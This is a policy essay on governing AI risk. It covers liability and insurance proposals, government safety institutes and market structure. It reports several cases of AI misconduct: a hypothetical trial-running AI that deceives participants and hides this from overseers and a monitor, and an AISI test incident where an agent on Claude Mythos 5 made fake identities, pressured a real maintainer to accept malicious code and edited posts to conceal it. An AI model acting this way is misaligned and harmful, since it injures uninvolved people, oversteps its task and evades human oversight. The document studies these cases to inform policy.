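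The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design, missing warnings and broken warranties, as well as strict liability. A business that deployed the system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

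One type of claim under the bill depends on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative design, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The existence of such a design could be hard to prove for misalignment, since nobody knows one that reliably prevents it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposed the bill, arguing that it would set back American AI and the economy.

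After the break-ins of 2026, members of Congress proposed liability for something much closer to misalignment. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The sponsors argued that the bill would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The following week, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. The owners of the systems that Anthropic's models entered were such third parties.

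Other proposals would reduce developers' liability or replace state rules with federal ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking the AI output they rely on, and would require developers to publish information about their models. PYMNTS reported that Lummis denied this was blanket immunity. A September 2026 Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the wording, the overridden laws could include AB 316.

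The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

### A developer that can't pay

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a theoretical model of accidents and found that, under strict liability, people and firms tend to take too little care when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

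Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected loss is $1 billion. A developer with $5 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so it expects to pay $5 million. If a $20 million safety measure would remove the risk, the public would gain far more than the measure costs, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

Ramakrishnan gives an example with more choices, in which the developer picks one of three levels of safety and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table adds the cost of each level to the damages the developer should expect to pay under strict liability.

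| Safety level | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected total if the developer can pay in full | Expected total if it has $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A developer that could pay damages in full would save money by choosing the comprehensive level, while one with $5 billion would choose the basic level. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the poorer company a better incentive, because it can avoid damages by being careful. If courts accepted the advanced level as reasonable care, the company would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic level. But it still wouldn't spend $200 million on the comprehensive level, even if courts required it, because carelessness would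 cost it only $60 million.

Shareholders of a developer valued at $1.5 trillion, by contrast, could lose all of that in a disaster. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss costs them $1.5 billion on average, more than the $1 billion expected loss in the first example, so they would have good reason to pay for safety. Victims might still not be fully compensated, because a company's market value is only what investors think its future profits are worth, and a catastrophe would lower that estimate. If the value fell by 80%, there would be at most $300 billion to pay a $1 trillion claim.

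Even a very rich developer has too little to lose when the possible harm is much greater than its value. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $20 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $20 billion, but the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company can lose only the value of their shares. A company might also put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Ramakrishnan warns that a company already expecting an earlier accident to bankrupt it could be tempted to race ahead and gamble on earning enough to survive.

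### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil starts from misalignment but proposes legal remedies. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer paper, calls alignment "primarily a technical problem" but "also a policy problem", because developers create risks that fall on other people. The longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

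*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) illustrates the punitive damages with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

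The company would therefore pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still existed and a court could still make it pay. This reasoning applies only to harm the company could not have paid for afterwards. If a very rich developer could have paid $300 billion of the $1 trillion, the punitive damages should reflect the other $700 billion and come to $1.4 billion.

American law makes such awards difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victim's loss, which in Weil's example is 200. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to change this. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that his proposal might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that accidents that signal a larger danger could be hard to identify. It also doubts that such awards would make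 developers more careful.

The award would also depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or investors to put up enough capital for the company to insure itself. The requirement would work much like a license, with an insurer in place of the regulator. It could also help the largest developers, which would find it easiest to insure themselves.

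Whether insurance makes a developer safer probably depends on liability and on what the insurer can see. Weil and Arnold (2025) told the group advising California on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken it when they can't. An AI insurer would therefore need to see training decisions, test results and incident records, which companies mostly share with outsiders only by choice.

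So far, many insurers have refused to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report from April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. These exclusions affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they may discourage customers without giving developers a specific safety standard to meet.

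A few companies, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, are trying to help insurers price AI risk and offer dedicated coverage, according to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI. The post's author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Tech Policy Press sees a hopeful parallel in cyber insurance. Insurers grew nervous about covering cyberattacks in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk, and safeguards such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. Those safeguards were well understood, but there is no proven cure for misalignment that insurers could require yet.

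Supporters of mandatory insurance often cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what nuclear power companies could owe after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to the cap. The public in effect bears any losses above the cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for the most serious AI accidents. Liability would be strict and capped, and would fall only on the developer, which would reduce lawsuits and help insurers limit their total exposure. Henson's *'I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds'* (2024) also combines strict liability for AI with insurance modeled on Price-Anderson.

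A cap on liability brings back the problem of the developer that can't pay. With a $20 billion cap, the 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm would cost any developer only $20 million in expected damages. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* defends a cap on the grounds that a company can't pay more than it has anyway. This is a fair defense for a developer with $5 billion, because the required insurance would let victims claim four times that amount. But the same cap would excuse a developer worth more than $1 trillion from damages it could have paid.

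*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the losses that private insurers can't, and charge developers according to the risk. In the $20 billion example, an accurate government premium would be $980 million, which would restore the full $1 billion cost. But officials would have to estimate how dangerous each developer's models were, and developers would lobby for lower premiums.

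AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in advance, receive payments from the developer in normal times, and lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. The money would still be available if the developer's shares became worthless.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for frontier AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or pay insurers to bear it.

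### Proof, delay and the worst disasters

Even a solvent developer may escape liability if the victim can't prove what caused the harm. A victim might show that the company skipped a safety test but be unable to show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil takes this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement to prove causation in negligence cases. In one well-known decision, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

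Liability is harder to establish for open-weight models. After a cyberattack, victims may be unable to show which model the attacker downloaded, whereas a company that runs the model itself usually has logs. Liability could therefore encourage developers to release open weights, even though that is riskier. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because under negligence a jury could find the decision to release the weights careless.

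Courts are also slow. Weil concedes that AI may develop faster than judges can change the law, and wants legislatures to announce the rules early, since companies respond to what they expect to pay.

No court can award damages after human extinction, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks obviously uninsurable on the commercial market. Weil's answer is near-miss damages, but he admits they would fail if developers expected few small accidents before a large one. He also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. Someone who agrees with MIRI that people would get no second attempt has little reason to rely on this remedy.

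Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree mainly over the harm that strict liability could do to useful products. A model that finds software flaws may protect many people who never pay its developer. If the developer had to pay for every attack that used the model, Ramakrishnan argues, it might withhold the model even when it did more good than harm. Weil would subsidize beneficial work through grants, tax credits and prizes rather than let companies impose risks on others, but he offers no way to match the subsidies to the benefits. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make insurance more expensive and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

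Liability can also make it costly for a company to learn about its own mistakes. In a lawsuit, findings like those from Anthropic's search of its transcripts could help prove what caused an injury, or show that the company knew of a danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on AI companies to discover the risks of their own models. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, but doubts this would fully solve the problem.

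### Who chooses the repair?

A court that awards damages decides how much a developer owes, not how it must change its model. If Anthropic had to pay for the break-ins, it could add alignment exercises to training, seal its test networks, release models more slowly, or change nothing and pay again next time. Weil sees this freedom as an advantage because he thinks companies know their technology better than regulators do, and that strict liability would push them to look for new safety methods instead of just following established ones.

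Liability is still an external constraint, because a court can seize the assets of a company that refuses to pay. But it could easily lead to more alignment research inside AI companies. If that research failed, the developer would pay for the harm, rather than the people it harmed. Liability gives the critics part of what they want, since a jury could reject a company's view that it had fixed a problem, though usually only after someone had been hurt.

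Compulsory insurance could give an outside insurer part of the decision at an earlier stage. The insurer might refuse to cover a test until someone had checked that the machines were offline. A developer that ignored this condition would lose its cover and, under Weil's proposal, could not then deploy the model.

Neither liability nor mandatory insurance gives companies enough reason to fund safety research that mainly helps others. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil describes alignment research as partly a public good, which liability alone can't supply. He would support it with prizes, subsidies and direct government investment.

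Ramakrishnan has become less confident that liability can be the main way to regulate AI. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to do so, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let government officials or independent firms check that work before harm occurs.

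## Can government AI safety institutes supply expertise outside the companies?

Officials can check a developer's safety work only if they understand it well enough to notice its flaws. Several governments have therefore created AI safety institutes, whose technical staff test advanced models and research their risks. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If these institutes can study misalignment well, that work doesn't have to happen inside the companies.

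### From "safety" to "security"

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million earlier that year. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and by May its technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to its progress reports. It is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

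In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The US AI Safety Institute began as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. The department also told it to focus on demonstrable national security risks and to assess foreign AI systems. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, including those it announced in May 2026.

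The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research. That year they together examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Australia, which has no frontier developer, announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to work with AISI on good testing practice and to share research findings. A smaller country can learn a lot this way without negotiating with every company, but shared findings don't give it access to unreleased models.

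The new names and instructions reflect worry about misuse and national security more than worry about misalignment. An official who fears hackers has good reason to test models closely even if no model ever develops a bad goal. AISI has still kept working on misalignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. The institute has also studied how chatbots inform voters, how criminals could use AI for fraud and whether AI makes office workers more productive.

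### One test before release

A developer decides how much government testers see. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers internal security information and access to its models at several stages of development, in configurations it did not offer to the public. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the researchers also received data from the company's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and tried to find ways around them. Anthropic used what they found to change its defenses.

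Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, AISI ran a similar test to see whether the model would attack uninvolved outsiders when its only instructions were to complete a hacking exercise. The testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which would have hidden what it was inclined to do. They used a tool called Petri, in which other AI models simulate the computers and websites, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Nothing the model did could reach the real internet.

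Astra took unauthorized actions, including creating fake identities, at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had reached a more favorable conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

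Both results could be right, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding and badly in a hacking contest it is struggling to win. AISI's test also may not show how Astra would act toward a target it thought was real, because in 89% of runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

AISI published its report on September 28, more than three weeks after the release. By then OpenAI was selling Astra with new safeguards, including a system that monitors for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools for a customer. OpenAI said its own internal use of Astra had shaped these safeguards, so they are not good evidence that the public test changed the product. Anthropic's response to the 2025 tests is better evidence that a company will act on what government testers find.

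### The July 2026 test

AISI's most important finding about misalignment came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare two simulated computer networks. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff ended every run within an hour of the alert and then found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the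 other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools, whereas in Anthropic's own incidents a misconfiguration had left the machines online. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered this access quickly enough as models became more capable. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a configuration error in some runs made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time, and the misconduct had begun three days before the alert.

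Those errors don't explain every case, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. But they do show that moving a test from a company to a public laboratory doesn't make it safe. AISI's skilled staff had followed what it described as common practice in the field, which had not kept up with the models. A warning from Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applied to the testers as much as to the models. He said after the disclosure that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

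AISI has since required its staff to justify internet access for each cyber test. It said it would also introduce live monitoring and check that every task has a legitimate solution. These measures are close to the changes Anthropic made after its own incidents.

### What outside investigators added

In its first response, Anthropic focused on the testing and said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" more capable agents, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

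An agent working on a long task can't keep its whole record in view, so from time to time it replaces the record with a summary and continues from there. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

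After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's clearly invalid arguments always favored continuing. They called this "motivated reasoning", which closely resembles the biased reasoning Anthropic had identified in the separate PyPI incident.

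They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behavior was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
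| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because of obstacles such as being unable to open an account on a website. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past them, so the reasons behind the attack rates matter as much as the rates themselves.

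Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but far more of their runs included a suspicion that their alignment was being tested. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore would not credit the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic had itself warned against reading too much into similar results in September, but unlike AISI, it sells the newer models and has an interest in crediting its training.

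AISI could also compare companies. It read the full written reasoning of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which competitors have little reason to show each other, so it could establish that the problem was not unique to Anthropic.

The institute could not see how either company had trained its models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they called their evidence indirect. Outsiders could show that the model reasoned badly, but only Anthropic could trace part of the fault to its own training decisions.

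AISI was also investigating an incident it had helped cause, and an institute in that position might prefer an explanation that stresses the model's behavior. Its October report is mostly about the model, but it also says that alignment is only one safeguard and that a test environment should prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. AISI had publicly disclosed its own errors in August, and it is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

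### Access that a company can refuse

About a month after AISI's disclosure, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined a second time and that OpenAI might also keep new models from the institute.

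The reason is not clear. The timing may make the decision look like a reaction to the incident. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations, but Ticong points out that this can't be the whole explanation, since Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction when AISI tested it. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. AISI's October results include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, with their cyber classifiers off and their reasoning visible, so AISI did get unusual access to both models. However, its access to Mythos 5.1 came too late to influence the release.

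By the refusal test, AISI's control is weak except over open-weight models, which it can examine without a company's permission. In 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The most capable models are closed, so AISI needs permission to examine them.

The case for voluntary cooperation is that a good test requires the developer's help as well as its model. The developer's engineers have to switch off filters, supply unfinished versions and explain how the safeguards work. A company that trusts the testers may show them weaknesses it would hide from a regulator that could fine it. AISI has used this kind of relationship to look for flaws in the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. Members of the public could not have tested those systems.

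A legal right of access need not end such cooperation. The European Commission has both that right and power over releases, but Britain could give AISI only the right to test models before release and leave decisions to block them to a separate regulator. Companies might share less beyond what the law required, but they could no longer withhold a model altogether.

People also move between the institutes and the companies. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving joined as chief scientist from Google DeepMind. A ban on such hiring would deprive the institute of expertise, but testers who hope to return to the industry may be lenient toward it. AISI's reports on Astra and Mythos 5 don't seem lenient, but readers can't see which tests an institute decided not to run. Irving has since moved to lead Resolution, the nonprofit alignment organization,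 so not everyone who leaves the institute returns to a company.

### Does public testing keep attention on the model?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI and society, argued in its 2024 report *Under the radar?* that evaluations alone can't establish that a model is safe. It reasoned that safety also depends on where and how people use the model, and that developers can tailor a model to known tests. The institute has also argued for making such tests part of a regulatory system with legal powers.

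The July incident supports that criticism. The same model would have done less damage on a sealed network, and its misconduct depended partly on a badly written task. A score for the model alone would have reflected neither factor. Newer models can also recognize tests, which makes such scores even less reliable.

Public institutes therefore answer only part of the critique. AISI has done serious research on misalignment and published conclusions that a developer had reason to dislike, so calling a danger misalignment doesn't confine the research to company laboratories. But the research still focuses on the model, and the developer still makes the fixes. If Anthropic had left its training unchanged after reading AISI's findings, the institute could only have published another report.

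AISI also funds alignment research by others. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects and said that new partners had raised its total funding to £27 million. That total is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety and related work in 2025, but the grants let university researchers work on alignment without joining a developer. The money is not wholly independent of the industry, since Anthropic was one of the Alignment Project's original backers.

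A separate AISI program offered up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns how society withstands the effects of AI. AISI announced 20 awards in April 2025. That program is a better answer to critics who want public money spent on more than the model itself. For the alignment researchers, access is a harder problem than funding. AISI can fund them, but it can't promise them a company's unreleased models because it has no right to those models itself.

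## Does concern about misalignment leave market structure alone?

AISI needs permission to test the most capable models because a few companies own them. Some critics see that concentration as a danger in itself and think talk of misaligned models distracts people from it. Remedies for concentration would change who may own which parts of the industry, or who can afford to enter it. People worried about misalignment also consider market structure, but their reasoning often leads them to want fewer developers, while antitrust advocates want power spread more widely.

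### Separating the cloud from the models

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud layer, and all three also build models or have invested in companies that do. These companies could favor their own model businesses when chips are scarce, or charge rival developers more.

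The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, studied three of these relationships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), says Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services. Some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. Staff warned that the terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and that cloud companies could use confidential information about the developers to build competing products. The report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

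Merger control lets officials block an acquisition or attach conditions to it. It is poorly suited to AI partnerships because an investor can gain influence without buying the company. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control. Courts can limit exclusive deals after companies have signed them. In September 2025, the judge in the US case over Google's search monopoly barred exclusive distribution contracts for several Google products, including its Gemini app.

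Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance. Their model for separating businesses is a 1906 law that stopped railroads from carrying goods they had a stake in, which removed their reason to favor their own cargo. A similar rule for AI would stop a cloud company from also running a model business. Regulators could check compliance easily, because they would only need to know whether the company owns the forbidden business. A milder rule would let the company keep both businesses but require it to serve rivals on equal terms at published prices, which is harder to police.

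They also propose a public cloud, which would compete with the private ones and give researchers affordable computing power. They warn that a government program that only bought computing time from the three big companies could entrench them further. Another possibility is a research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and government.

These remedies could help with misalignment too. Public computing would let alignment researchers run larger experiments without joining a developer, though they would still need access to companies' models. A cloud provider with no stake in its customers' models would be a more credible source of records about large training runs. SB 1047 combined safety duties with a proposal for public computing, so worry about losing control of AI has not always excluded this kind of remedy. But cheaper computing could also help new companies enter the race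 to build the most powerful models, and some theory suggests that more competitors would make that race more dangerous.

### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

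A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *μ* and *e* are both 1, and the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Two teams start with a safety level of 0.5. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

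With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 still gains a team 0.005, but the team now loses only 0.002 from the added risk, because a team that will probably lose the race is less exposed to the danger of its own AI. The teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2 and the risk reaches 80%. When teams know nothing about capabilities, they settle on *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or on full safety if that formula gives 1 or more.

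The paper's formulas give different results when teams know more, or when capability matters more than risk-taking:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *μ* = 6, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8% | 19% |

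Adding teams reduces the risk in only one of these cases, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the second-place team is close behind, which happens more often when there are more teams.

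In this model, ignorance is always safest, which is a problem for proposals to publish measures of AI capability, such as the loss figures Anthropic released in December. Companies would need a shared measure to check compliance with an agreement to slow down, but without an agreement, each company could use the same figures to see how close its rivals were.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no outsider sets the rules. In practice, an unsafe AI model can be hard to sell, and OpenAI held one back in September partly because of unauthorized behavior. The theoretical model also leaves out the harm a winner could do with an AI that works exactly as intended, which many antitrust advocates fear.

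The assumption that nobody sets the rules matters most for policy. Suppose an inspector could make every team in the worked example keep its safety level to at least 0.9. Each team would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk would be 10% whether there were two teams or five. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyze such a rule, but their model suggests that reducing the number of developers matters less if someone can enforce a minimum standard.

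### One project or many?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge or form joint projects. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium, partly to reduce the chance of misaligned or runaway systems. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would ban everyone else from developing it and would share the benefits.

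This would replace the companies competing at the frontier with a public monopoly and take the final decision about safety away from them. Concern about misalignment can therefore lead to a larger change in market structure than most antitrust advocates want.

They object mainly that a monopoly is dangerous whoever runs it. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that concentration in AI worsens inequality, gives a few firms too much political influence and leaves critical infrastructure exposed if one supplier fails. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* adds surveillance, manipulation and the capture of public infrastructure. Some people who worry about catastrophe share this concern. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 that merging Western efforts into a single project was probably a bad idea, largely because it would concentrate so much power.

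Supporters of a joint project can reply that dispersing power doesn't help if any one of many developers can cause a disaster. That reply is persuasive if a single misaligned model could kill everyone, but less so if the likely accidents are serious and recoverable. In that case, a second developer's system could replace a faulty one, and that developer's researchers might notice a problem that the first missed.

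Utility regulation is a partial compromise. A government could accept that only a few developers will train frontier models but require them to offer those models to all customers on equal terms, an approach Narechania and Sitaraman consider. But this rule would need an exception for dangerous models such as Claude Mythos, and the developer could abuse that exception to shut out competitors unless someone else decided when it applied.

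### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could stop racing without merging by agreeing to delay their models. But American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal in themselves. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", based on whether they help or harm competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for three months, a plaintiff could call that a restriction on output.

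Safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. EU law allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but only if they leave enough competition in the market. A pause that bound every frontier developer might fail that test.

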